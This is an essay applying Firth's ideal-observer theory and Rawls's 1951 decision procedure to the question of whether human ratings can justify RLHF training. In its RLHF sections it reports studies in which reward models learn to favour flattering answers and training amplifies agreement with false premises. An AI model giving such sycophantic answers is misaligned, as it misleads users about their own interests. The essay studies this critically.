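# Ideal-Judge Theories as a Justification for Training AI on Human Ratings: Definition or Evidence?

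## What training on ratings involves and what needs justifying

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites as the main early reference a 2017 paper in which programs learned to play Atari games from people's choices between samples of play. The method became famous with the chatbot ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model. Much of its effect is on style, but developers also use it to shape what a system refuses, how frank it is, and how it treats a person who wants reassurance.

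A developer who trains a system on human ratings needs a reason to think that people's approval is worth training toward. One defence draws on theories in moral philosophy that give a special role to the reactions of a good judge. If the answers to moral questions depend on what good judges would approve, then asking people to judge seems a sensible place to start. Whether this defence succeeds depends partly on how the developer uses those judgments in training.

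### From ratings to behaviour

In the standard method, the developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text and trains it on example dialogues until it answers questions. Raters then score or compare the model's outputs for further training. A rater usually sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Some developers ask for scores from 1 to 5 or a ranking of several outputs, but they often reduce these to pairs of one chosen and one rejected output (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Each pick is a verdict, meaning one judgment that something is right, wrong, better or worse.

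The developer uses the verdicts to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small addition at the end so that it returns a single number for any prompt and output. In the last step, the system writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Raters judge only a limited set of pairs, and the reward model extends their verdicts to outputs that no rater saw.

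The link between verdicts and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual verdicts most probable. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore does not mean that an output is good in any absolute sense, and one terrible answer can score far above another.

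### A candid answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a business plan and asks whether it is good. The plan is poor because its costs exceed any plausible sales. The chatbot produces two answers. The candid one points out the problem and advises the user to rework the figures before borrowing money. The flattering one praises the idea and the user's energy, and wishes them luck. A hundred raters compare the two, and 60 prefer the flattering answer.

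The gap d is the flattering answer's score minus the candid answer's score. The best-fitting d is the one at which the formula gives the observed share, 0.6, so d = ln(60/40) = 0.405. Fitting lowers a penalty, the average of −ln P over the verdicts, where P is the probability the model gave to each rater's choice. With no gap, the penalty is 0.693. It reaches its minimum, 0.673, when the flattering answer scores 0.405 higher. If the candid answer scored 0.405 higher instead, the penalty would be 0.754, and fitting would push the scores back toward favouring the flattering answer.

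The last step of training uses the score, which does not preserve the 60–40 split. If a developer trained the system only to raise the score, with no limits, the system would give the flattering answer every time, and the 40 raters who disagreed would have no influence on what users read. (Developers do set limits, partly because of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.) The effect also extends beyond business plans, because the reward model fits one set of parameters to many prompts. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model can pick up a general rule that agreement is good, and training against it can then amplify agreement with false premises.

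The 60–40 split is invented, but it is not far from real data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to score the responses in three collections of human comparisons on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. In the collection that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between the answers of different models, and 52% for Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries.

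Much of that agreement was deserved, since users often say true things. But the collections differ on claims that need correction. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, the more validating response had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The prompts and instructions differed as well as the raters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters. Still, it is evidence against assuming that any pool of raters would favor flattery. Which answer scores higher depends partly on whom the developer asks and how.

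### The missing premise

The flattering answer may really be better, perhaps because the user needed encouragement to keep going and would have found the hole in the figures within a week. Or the candid answer may be better, and 60 raters chose praise because praise is pleasant to read. The hundred verdicts, the penalty and the fitted gap of 0.405 are the same in both cases. Fitting cannot distinguish the two cases because its only inputs are the outputs and the verdicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states formally that developers train the reward model to approximate human preferences, while the true reward remains unobserved.

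Adding raters would not tell the developer whether people are right to like the flattering answer. Going from a hundred raters to ten thousand would only make the 60% figure more precise, cutting its standard error from about five percentage points to half a point. Checking that raters agree with one another has the same limit. If tiredness or working conditions push all the raters in one direction, the usual quality control based on agreement leaves the bias in place, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains.

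Getting from "most raters preferred this" to "the system may be trained to do this" requires a further premise, and the argument that supplies it can be called the licence. Some candidate premises are more plausible than others. One is that whatever most raters prefer is better, but this would justify flattery, and few people would accept it on reflection. A more modest premise is that raters pick the better answer more often than not, at least on certain kinds of question. A third is that people are entitled to get what they like, whether or not it is good for them. Each premise needs its own defence, and fitting the system more closely to the ratings will not provide one.

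Researchers have sometimes presented the method's ethical neutrality as a strength. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and co-authors, which describes learning from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that enough feedback is available. That is a fair description of the fitting, but a procedure that works equally well on any set of values gives no reason to prefer the values it received, so the method cannot justify its own use. Lambert and colleagues list among the unstated presumptions of RLHF that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values, and they hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for specifying the ethics.

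### Which ratings need a moral premise

Ratings on matters of taste don't raise this problem, because there is no further fact for the raters to get wrong. If raters prefer short paragraphs to long ones, or a warm tone to a brisk one, a developer can train for that on the ordinary commercial ground that people like it and it harms nobody.

Usefulness is a little harder. People can be wrong about whether advice works, but this is usually a practical question, and often somebody can check. Users also have some authority over what is useful to them, and a rater generally is not the user. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's collection had to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves.

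Ratings of harm, honesty and fairness are judgments about what the system owes to people, including people outside the conversation. A majority of raters can be wrong about this even when every rater is sincere and satisfied with the result. A developer who trains on these ratings relies on a moral premise, even if nobody has stated it.

The data do not always separate matters of taste from matters such as honesty. A rater who picks the flattering answer might be responding to its tone or its usefulness, or might have judged that bluntness would be unkind, and the developer receives the same click in each case. A justification for relying on raters in matters of taste does not extend to honesty just because one click recorded both.

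A prior worry is whether the clicks measure anything at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the standard pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference about the output, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters recovers the signal when they disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better than the other. They trust it much less for judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters may make up a view on the spot or read the question differently. So the assumption is weakest on many of the questions that need a moral premise. Even where it holds, a stable, perfectly measured preference could still be for the wrong answer.

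### Human ratings, AI ratings and written principles

Few leading developers now rely on human ratings alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes raters as marking outputs good or bad "according to a policy that tells them what to prefer". It still treats human feedback as the basis for getting human values into AI, with newer techniques as supplements.

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes the main supplements. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two outputs using a principle from a written list called the constitution. Training then proceeds as usual on these comparisons. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a statement of how it intends its models to behave, and has trained its reasoning models to refer to written policies about safety and behaviour. A more recent technique uses a rubric for each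 prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. A rubric for the business plan might give five points for stating that the costs exceed the sales and take one off for empty praise.

A rubric like that would reverse the raters' result, and in this case most people would welcome that. But the developer would then need a reason to trust the rubric over the 60 raters, and the AI judge cannot provide one. The developer would have to justify the principles, and the reliance on the people who chose and worded them, instead of the raters' verdicts.

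The wording can matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead an AI judge to favour agreeable answers, and their final list included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small language model for 1,000 steps against rubrics that emphasised such values, and compared this with training against rubrics that suppressed them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. This is a modest effect in one small model, the values were picked because they looked likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. Still, it suggests that principles that seem unobjectionable can reward flattering answers in practice.

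### Two ways a good judge could supply the licence

The philosophers whose theories bear most directly on the licence wrote within a year of each other. In a 1952 article, Roderick Firth analysed moral terms through the reactions of an "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, imagines vividly, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On this analysis, to call an act wrong is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way.

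Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, started instead from people one might actually meet. His competent judges are reasonable, sympathetic people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case, and he selects them by those traits, not by what they decide. If a set of principles would reproduce the verdicts such people give in favourable conditions, that is one reason to accept it, though reflection may still show that some of the verdicts were mistaken.

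Each approach suggests a different justification for training on ratings. On the definitional reading, to be right is to be what a specified judge would approve. On the evidential reading, good judges' verdicts are reasons, which can be overturned, to accept a claim or principle about what is right. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) draws the contrast from the definitional side, where the ideal observer's approval makes acts right and the observer is not just good at spotting acts that were already right.

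If an ideal observer who knew everything about the user and the business plan approved of the flattering answer in the way Firth's analysis requires, then on the definitional reading the answer could not be wrong. If instead 60 out of 100 competent judges preferred it, then on the evidential reading the developer would have some reason to think it the better answer, but learning that the user had borrowed heavily because of it could be reason enough to change their mind.

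## Claiming that an ideal observer's reaction defines what is right

Firth's 1952 article, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, analyzes statements of the form "x is P", where x is an act and P is a term such as "right" or "wrong". On this analysis, the statement means that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions. For the statement to be true, everyone who fits the description of an ideal observer must react in that way.

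### What "dispositional" and "absolutist" mean

To call salt soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, which would be true even if no water existed. Firth treats rightness as a dispositional property of the same kind. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, a Polish study of the theory, gives the general form: if a suitably described observer existed, and suitable conditions held, that observer would have certain reactions. So the analysis doesn't require an ideal observer to exist.

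Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth used "absolutist" to mean "not relativistic", and that he counted an analysis as relativistic if it needed words whose meaning varies with the speaker, such as "I". An absolutist analysis in this sense can still allow exceptions to moral rules, since an ideal observer could approve of one lie and condemn another.

Firth's formula refers to the same observers no matter who uses it, so if one rater calls the flattering answer wrong and another denies it, they contradict each other and at least one is mistaken. If "this answer is wrong" instead meant "I disapprove of this answer", both raters could be telling the truth, each about their own attitude. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that it ties moral truth to an agent's mental states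 while still allowing people to disagree about a single matter.

### The observer's characteristics

Firth had to give the observer only ordinary psychological characteristics, because describing the observer as someone who reacts correctly would assume what the analysis sets out to define. Firth found these characteristics by looking at what people already expect of a good moral judge and taking those qualities to their limit.

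The ideal observer knows every non-moral fact. Firth thought that requiring only the relevant facts would make the definition circular. A fact is relevant to whether an act is wrong if an ideal observer would react differently without knowing it, so the definition of an ideal observer would use a term that itself has to be defined by reference to an ideal observer.

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher sympathetic to the theory, tried to solve this problem by counting a fact as relevant if awareness of it would change the reaction of a normal, disinterested and dispassionate person. Firth replied that whether a fact changes the reaction depends on what else the person knows. Suppose an observer learns that a man has married, but doesn't know that he had promised to marry someone else. The news doesn't change the observer's reaction, so the test wrongly marks it as irrelevant. Campbell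 tries to repair Brandt's test by adding the facts in every possible order and counting a fact as relevant if removing it ever changes the reaction. This may work as a definition, but nobody could carry out the test.

Raters have the same problem. A rater who does not know that the user is about to borrow money has no reason to care about interest rates, and so will not ask about them, even though the answer would change the verdict. If raters are told to consider "all relevant information", somebody still has to decide which information is relevant.

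The observer also imagines every fact vividly, a trait Firth called omnipercipience. He included it because people sometimes disqualify themselves as judges when they cannot picture what is at stake. He took seriously the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than siblings largely because a stranger's joys and sorrows are harder to imagine. Campbell doubts that this trait achieves what Firth wanted, since a vindictive observer with a vivid imagination would only know better how to hurt people.

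Firth replaced impartiality with two further characteristics, disinterestedness and dispassionateness. Jaśtal explains that everyday impartiality means keeping one's own feelings and interests from distorting a judgment, which presupposes a set of values to judge by. An observer whose reactions are supposed to determine what is valuable cannot start with such a set. Firth therefore defined disinterestedness through properties that nobody can define without using a proper name or a word like "my". A person has a particular interest in something if they want it, believe that it has such a property, and would want it less without that belief. A rater has an interest of this kind if she hopes the flattering answer will win because it came from her own employer's model, but not if she hopes it will win because it is kind. Dispassionateness applies the same idea to emotions and excludes feelings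 such as jealousy or hatred of a particular person.

The last two characteristics are consistency and being otherwise a normal human being. People discard earlier moral opinions when they notice that they were inconsistent, so a judge who cannot be faulted has to be consistent. The observer has to be otherwise normal because Firth arrived at it by idealising human judges and their reactions.

Firth deliberately left love and compassion off the list. He thought that they made someone a better person but not necessarily a better judge, and that whatever they contributed to judging came from knowledge and disinterestedness. Later philosophers have sometimes missed this. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare, for example, described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone and cited only Firth for the view.

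Firth accepted that his ideal observer was superhuman. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's remark that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God."

### Brandt's list of merits, and the problem of disagreement

In 1955 Brandt listed seven advantages of Firth's theory, which Kawall reproduces. Some concern how well it fits moral life as people know it:

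- it can treat as relevant all the facts that people on reflection think relevant;
- it explains why the acts that people call right are so varied;
- it explains how people can agree on what an act involves and still disagree about whether it is right;
- it explains why feelings, and especially sympathy, have a proper place in moral thinking.

The theory's other three advantages matter more to a developer. First, it allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect. Second, it gives people a reason to value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and to drop opinions of their own that came from self-interest or ignorance. Third, it improves on emotivism, the view that moral statements express the speaker's feelings, because it can explain how a person's moral judgment can differ from what that person likes. A rater can enjoy a flattering answer and still judge it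 the worse one, but the rating may record the enjoyment instead of the judgment.

Brandt nevertheless thought two ideal observers might disagree. Two people could attend to the same features of a case, make no mistake that either could point out, and still react in opposite ways. On his view, a definition of "right" that doesn't refer to the speaker can therefore still be relativist. The objection is serious because Firth's list determines what the observer knows and removes some sources of bias, but does little to determine what the observer cares about. Richard Henson complained in 1956 that he saw no reason to suppose such an observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy.

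The obvious answer is that a normal human being does approve of other people's happiness, other things being equal. Jaśtal notes that supporters of the theory seem to assume that human nature is the same across history and culture, so that everyone who met the conditions would react alike. But this answer depends on what "normal" means. Campbell asks what would follow if it meant statistically typical and an accident killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths. Their reactions would become the normal ones, and cruelty might become right. Defining "normal" by people as they actually are now avoids this, but it makes morality depend on a fact about the present population.

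The wording of Firth's analysis also determines what follows if ideal observers disagree. If "right" means that any ideal observer would approve, one dissenter makes it false that the act is right. If "wrong" means that any ideal observer would disapprove, one approving observer makes it false that the act is wrong. The theory stays absolutist in Firth's sense, since these results are the same for every speaker, but it implies that an act on which ideal observers disagree is neither right nor wrong.

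Thomas Carson accepted something close to this. In a 1984 passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, he argued that if ideal observers would agree on only some moral issues, there is an objectively correct view on some moral questions but not all. By 2000, according to Kawall, Carson had moved to a theory on which God's preferences determine what is right in any world where a suitable God exists, and a form of ideal observer theory applies otherwise.

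Carson's 1984 position seems the most defensible of these, and it limits how much a developer can use the definition. Ideal observers would presumably agree about an answer that helps someone torture a prisoner, but they might well disagree about whether to encourage a nervous entrepreneur or spell out the flaws in the plan. If they disagree, neither answer is better in Firth's sense.

### The licence as an argument

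Brandt also put the theory in comparative form. On this version, one thing is better than another if anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer it. This form suits raters who choose between two outputs.

1. For one output to be better than another is for any ideal observer to prefer it.
2. On the outputs in question, these raters' verdicts match what an ideal observer would prefer.
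3. So the outputs that these raters favour are the better ones, and a developer may train a system toward them.

The definition in line 1 is a claim about what moral words mean, and a philosopher can argue for it without any evidence about raters. The matching premise in line 2 is a claim about particular people doing a particular job, and only evidence about them can support it. It could be false because, for example, the raters might be tired or know too little about business.

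The definition does not support the matching premise, although both mention human approval. If every rater clicked at random, the matching premise would be false, but the definition would be exactly as plausible as before. A developer could also fill line 2 with either the voters of Chatbot Arena or the raters of Community Alignment, who were less inclined to validate bad moral claims, without changing line 1. Line 1 therefore gives the developer no reason to trust one group over the other.

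The definition does specify what raters would need in order to match the ideal observer, and the requirements are severe. Of the characteristics on Firth's list, a developer can safely assume only that raters are normal human beings. Raters do not know whether the user will borrow money because of the reply, and they may never have seen a small business fail. They are paid, they get bored, and they may contradict a verdict they gave an hour earlier.

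If ideal observers agree about the two answers on which the raters split 60–40, then at least 40 of the hundred raters failed to match them, and possibly 60 did. If ideal observers disagree, neither answer is better and the raters had nothing to match. In both cases, nothing in the theory corresponds to the fitted gap between the two scores. The reward model also scores outputs that no rater saw, so the matching premise has to hold for those scores too.

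Raters probably react as an ideal observer would on easy cases. But the definition doesn't establish that their reactions match the observer's, so the developer still has to argue that they do.

### Whether anyone can know how the observer would react

Some philosophers think no such argument could succeed, because nobody can tell what an omniscient being would approve of. In 1994, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord presented this worry as one that shaped the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who judged character from a more ordinary point of view. Sayre-McCord did not offer it as an objection of his own. On this view, people cannot take up the ideal observer's position or anticipate its reactions, which depend on subtle and distant effects that nobody can trace. People who sincerely tried to guess would disagree just as they do now, and would be left without a common standard.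 Linda Zagzebski adds that effort may be enough to make a person impartial, but that imagining being omniscient is far harder, let alone imagining how one would then respond.

If they are right, a developer could never have grounds for the matching premise. Kawall answers each of their points, mainly by arguing that people need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, not occupy its standpoint. A person can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. Similarly, anyone with decent knowledge of a situation and a reasonably good character can usually tell how an ideal observer would respond to it. Mistakes are possible, but few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty, or that a person who knows something must also know that they know it.

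Kawall separates distant facts into two kinds. An ideal observer's view of a white lie might conceivably depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given a reason to believe it, and this deserves about as much attention as the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us. Other hidden facts clearly matter, such as unforeseeable consequences and a skilled liar's true motives. Kawall grants that people will sometimes get these cases wrong, but attributes this to human limits that are a problem for every moral theory, including utilitarianism, since utilitarians cannot foresee all the consequences of an act either.

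Kawall also insists that the theory is an account of what rightness is, not a decision procedure, so it does not tell anyone to imagine being omniscient before acting. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child does the right thing without thinking about ideal observers. People who want to work out what is right can use whatever helps, such as conversation with others who notice their biases, the trained attention of a counsellor or an anthropologist, or the example of admirable people. Kawall's example of an admirable person is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Depression. Her commitments are evidence of what a virtuous ideal observer would approve, though Kawall stresses that even she could be mistaken.

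This is a good defence of the theory against the charge that it puts morality out of reach. It is less clear that the defence helps a developer who wants to use the definition to justify training AI on human ratings.

### What Kawall's reply does to the ratings

If reliable prediction is enough, a rater's verdict is evidence of which answer an ideal observer would prefer. That evidence can be weak or outweighed by better evidence, and the verdict itself does not make the candid answer better or worse. The definition only specifies what the verdict is evidence of. A developer who defends the matching premise in Kawall's way therefore keeps Firth's definition of rightness but takes an evidential view of ratings.

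The bat example hides a difficulty for that view. Zoologists can check their predictions about bats by watching bats, but nobody has ever watched an ideal observer. A developer who wants to know how often raters are right can compare them only with other human judgments, perhaps those of better-informed people or of exemplars like Day, and those are also fallible evidence of how an ideal observer would react. Kawall can accept this because he relies on a reliabilist theory of knowledge, on which a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. That may be enough to explain how moral knowledge is possible, but a developer has to give other people grounds for trusting a particular set of raters, and the mere possibility that those raters are reliable does not provide them.

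Kawall's better defence is that people are "not mere moral thermometers", because they can usually explain their reactions. Someone who condemns an act can point out that it involves torture, and can show how the reaction fits with their reactions to other cases of suffering. Such explanations let others check a judgment without access to an ideal observer. But the standard form of training on comparisons does not record them. Forty raters may have had an excellent reason for choosing the candid answer, but the reward model receives only their 40 choices. This uses people as the thermometers that Kawall says they are not, so a developer who wants to use his defence should collect the reasons too.

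Kawall also argues that an act can be right without being justified, or justified without being right, and this distinction bears on the licence's conclusion. He imagines a lunatic who puts fluoride in a village's water to poison people and happens to add the ideal dose for their teeth. The act is right by luck and earns no praise. In the reverse case, a person who takes proper care and acts in good faith can do the wrong thing without deserving blame. A developer whose raters happen to match the ideal observer, but who never checked whether they would, is in a position similar to the lunatic's, though without the malice. The claim that a system *may* be trained on certain ratings is a claim about justification, and Kawall excuses only ignorance that is not the agent's own fault.

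### An observer built out of actual people

The gap between raters and the observer would be smaller if the observer were less idealised. Ben-Moshe thinks Firth idealised the observer too much, and that it is unclear why the reactions of a being so detached from human feeling should bind or motivate anyone. His alternative draws on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in which the standard of judgment is an imagined "impartial spectator".

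The construction begins with ordinary social life, in which people judge others, notice that others judge them, and learn to see their own conduct through those eyes. Then they discover that the people around them are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter. Because they want to deserve praise, not just receive it, they start to imagine how a fair and well-informed bystander would see them. At this stage the bystander may still share their society's prejudices, just as a slaveholder can be perfectly fair among other slaveholders. But someone who learns more about the people that society leaves out, and imagines first their situation and then their point of view, can come to see that their interests count equally. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In his 1788 essay on the slave trade, Newton used what he had seen while living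 among Africans to correct falsehoods about them, and asked readers to imagine what captives felt on being taken aboard.

This observer needs only impartiality, sympathy and enough knowledge to judge the case at hand. On Ben-Moshe's account, each society may also be right about its own manners, so long as its norms respect everyone's interests. Smith remarked, for example, that a degree of politeness that would be admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court. Raters in different countries could therefore disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be without any of them being wrong, which Firth's theory does not easily allow.

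This version of the definitional reading comes closest to human raters, since its standard grows out of the reactions of people like them. But Ben-Moshe is explicit that the responses of an actual person, or of a whole community, have no authority in setting the standard if they do not meet the conditions. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, David Enoch presses theorists of this kind to explain why they privilege some responses over others. Smith observed that custom had led the ancient Greeks to tolerate the killing of infants, and a large pool of Greek raters would have produced clean data with high agreement in favour of it. In Smith's terms, a pool of raters is a crowd of actual bystanders, and people develop a conscience by learning to look past that crowd.

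The modest observer makes the matching premise easier to support. A developer cannot make raters omniscient, but can tell them the facts of the case, remove their stake in the outcome, and ask them to consider the position of everyone affected, including people who would never be hired as raters. People can meet these conditions to varying degrees. Ben-Moshe concedes that complicated cases, such as a difficult political decision, may still require more information than ordinary people can handle.

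Ben-Moshe's claim is also more limited than Firth's. He uses the observer mainly to supply a standard of correctness for moral judgments, not to say what moral words mean. He also mostly leaves open the rival possibility that the responses of people under good conditions are evidence of what is right but do not constitute it.

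## Claiming that competent judges' verdicts are evidence of what is right

Rawls had already worked out a procedure in 1951 for treating people's responses as evidence, the possibility that Ben-Moshe leaves open. He begins *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* by asking whether there is a reasonable way to decide, at least in some cases, whose interests should give way when people's interests conflict. In paragraph 1.3 he adds that the objectivity of ethics depends only on the answer, not on whether values exist as things in the world, whether emotions cause moral judgments, or how much moral codes vary between societies.

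### Choosing the judges

In paragraph 2.3, Rawls gives a competent judge four traits. First, the judge is intelligent, though normal intelligence is enough, since Rawls assumes that moral insight is not limited to brilliant people. Second, the judge knows what an average person knows about the world, as well as the particular facts of the case. Third, the judge is reasonable, and so follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays ready to reconsider, and tries to allow for personal biases. Fourth, the judge has sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience where possible and otherwise from imagination. Judges may not assume that their own preferences measure what something is worth to another person, and they must give each interest the care they would give it if it were their own.

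This is a much lower standard than Firth's. A rater looking at the business plan has to see that the costs exceed the sales, and to have some idea of what it is like to sink savings into a bad plan and to hear that a cherished idea won't work. She does not have to know whether the user's venture will fail.

Rawls insists in paragraph 2.4 that nobody may define competence by a judge's decisions or principles. He wants to be able to say that one ground for accepting a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it without being told to. If "competent" meant "applies this principle", competent judges would agree with it by definition, and their agreement would not be evidence for it. An AI developer would make this mistake if it hired only the raters whose verdicts on trial moral questions matched its own staff's, then cited the raters' agreement as evidence that the staff were right.

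The worry about circularity goes back to Rawls's 1950 doctoral dissertation, which based reasonable rules on the agreement of reasonable people. Kuklick (2022) remarks in *John Rawls and R. M. Hare* that a critic would call that reasoning circular. In the 1951 paper, Rawls tries to avoid the circle by choosing traits for competent judges that help people gain knowledge in any kind of inquiry. He contrasts this with ideologies, which claim that some race, class or institution has knowledge of justice because of features that have no known connection with knowing anything. Recruiting raters from several countries passes this test if they are recruited because they know from experience some interests that others would have to imagine.

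Sympathetic knowledge fits this account less well than the other traits do. A slaveholder may be intelligent, well informed and open to argument, and fail to qualify as a competent judge only because he does not weigh a slave's interests as he would his own. Few people will object to excluding him, but the requirement that excludes him, equal care for everyone's interests, is a moral one. Rawls supports it only by saying that people believe such habits are necessary for fair decisions. So his way of selecting judges depends partly on a moral requirement, even though it ignores their verdicts.

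### Choosing the verdicts

Competent people make bad judgments when they are frightened, bribed or in a hurry, so in paragraph 2.5 Rawls accepts only verdicts that meet seven conditions. He calls these considered judgments.

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably an ordinary case that is not especially difficult.
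- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases in the same way.
- The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

Most of these conditions remove familiar causes of error, but feeling certain does not guarantee being right. Rawls distinguishes this feeling, which he calls "certitude", from certainty, which he treats as a logical relation between a claim and its evidence. He asks for certitude because it seems more useful to study verdicts that people stand by than verdicts that seem confused even to those who gave them.

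The ban on applying principles has the most awkward consequence for training. Rawls plans to use the verdicts to test principles, and a verdict derived from a principle cannot test that principle. (A judge may still rely on a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep promises.) *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes raters who mark outputs under a policy that tells them what to prefer. If the policy tells them to prefer candour, ratings that favour candour show that they followed the policy but give no reason to think the policy is good. The same holds for an AI judge working from a constitution. A developer can use raters to apply a policy or to find out whether it is right, but cannot use the same ratings for both.

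### Turning verdicts into principles

In paragraphs 3.1 to 3.6, Rawls next looks for an explication of the considered judgments. He means a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each as the judges did without the principles.

Suppose competent judges agree on three cases involving honesty. They condemn a doctor who hid a diagnosis and a seller who called a rotten ladder sound, but not a woman who praised her neighbour's clumsy watercolours. "Always tell the whole truth" fails as an explication because it condemns the woman. "Tell people unwelcome facts when they would otherwise act to their own cost" matches the judges' verdicts in all three cases. A single agreed case that it got wrong would show that it was unsatisfactory. Rawls also wants as few principles as possible, since a separate principle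 for each case would explain nothing.

In paragraph 3.4 Rawls says that an explication is not an analysis of what ethical words mean or of what people intend to say when they use them. This is the main difference from Firth. Someone who thinks Firth is wrong about the meaning of "right" can still accept Rawls's whole procedure. Rawls adds that an explication is not a theory of what causes the verdicts. It makes no difference to an explication whether the verdicts come from insight into moral properties or from emotions produced by upbringing.

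According to paragraph 3.5, Rawls's considered judgments give no reasons and only state which interest should win, given the facts of the case and the interests in conflict. A rater's click gives no reasons either. But Rawls's judgments come with those facts and interests, so someone can look for the principle behind them. A click doesn't show whom the rater expected to gain or lose.

A reward model also differs from an explication, though both extend a set of verdicts to new cases. Rawls requires an explication to consist of principles that an average competent person can understand in ordinary language. Nobody can read such principles from a reward model's parameters or discuss whether to accept them.

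### Testing the principles, and overturning verdicts

In paragraph 4.3, Rawls gives four grounds for accepting a principle. The first is that it reproduces the judges' verdicts. This counts in a principle's favor because individual quirks tend to cancel out over many judges and many kinds of case. Rawls asks readers to consider how little they would trust principles that reproduced the judgments of people under duress.

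The principle should also be able to win competent judges' free agreement after they have criticised it in open discussion and compared it with their own verdicts. It should be able to settle disputed questions and new ones in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls's example of a disputed question is the long debate over punishment. He compares this ability to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts unknown when it was proposed.

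A principle passes the last test if competent people keep it and give up some verdicts that conflict with it. Rawls says that competent people often blame others for character traits that those people would have had whatever they chose. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for what they could not have changed, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Finding the error behind the verdict, such as a mistaken belief about the facts or a narrow bias, is desirable but not essential. Rawls later called the result of this mutual adjustment of principles and verdicts reflective equilibrium.

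So the verdicts come first and count the most, but any of them can be corrected. In paragraph 4.4, Rawls says that ethics has to work piece by piece, and that people should expect satisfactory principles only for limited areas. A developer could likewise claim support for training on one kind of question without claiming it for the rest.

### What the verdicts are evidence of

Rawls models his procedure on inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a theory. In paragraph 4.5, a moral verdict corresponds to a judgment of credibility, meaning a judgment about how much some piece of evidence supports a claim, rather than to an observation such as a thermometer reading.

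Most people would agree that a drug trial with ten thousand patients supports a claim better than a similar trial with ten. People can form a rule about sample size from many such judgments. The rule gets its support from the judgments it matches, but people can also use it to correct other judgments, as when a vivid story about one patient has made them too confident. Rawls thinks moral principles can gain acceptance in the same way.

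"Evidence" here means a reason for accepting a principle as reasonable. Rawls says that a principle is more reasonable the more fully it satisfies the four tests together, but he gives no formula for how strong the reason is.

It is harder to settle whether verdicts are also evidence of a moral truth that exists independently of the procedure, because Rawls's wording supports both readings. In paragraph 2.6 he describes considered judgments as those most likely to be correct, which suggests that there is something for them to be correct about. Yet passing his tests shows only that a principle is reasonable. In paragraph 4.5 he connects the two by saying that if people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, as they have for knowing true and false, then his method is a likely way to tell when they have that knowledge. He does not argue directly that people have this capacity, but he proposes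 that finding principles that pass the tests would be evidence of it, just as the progress of science is evidence that people can know what is true.

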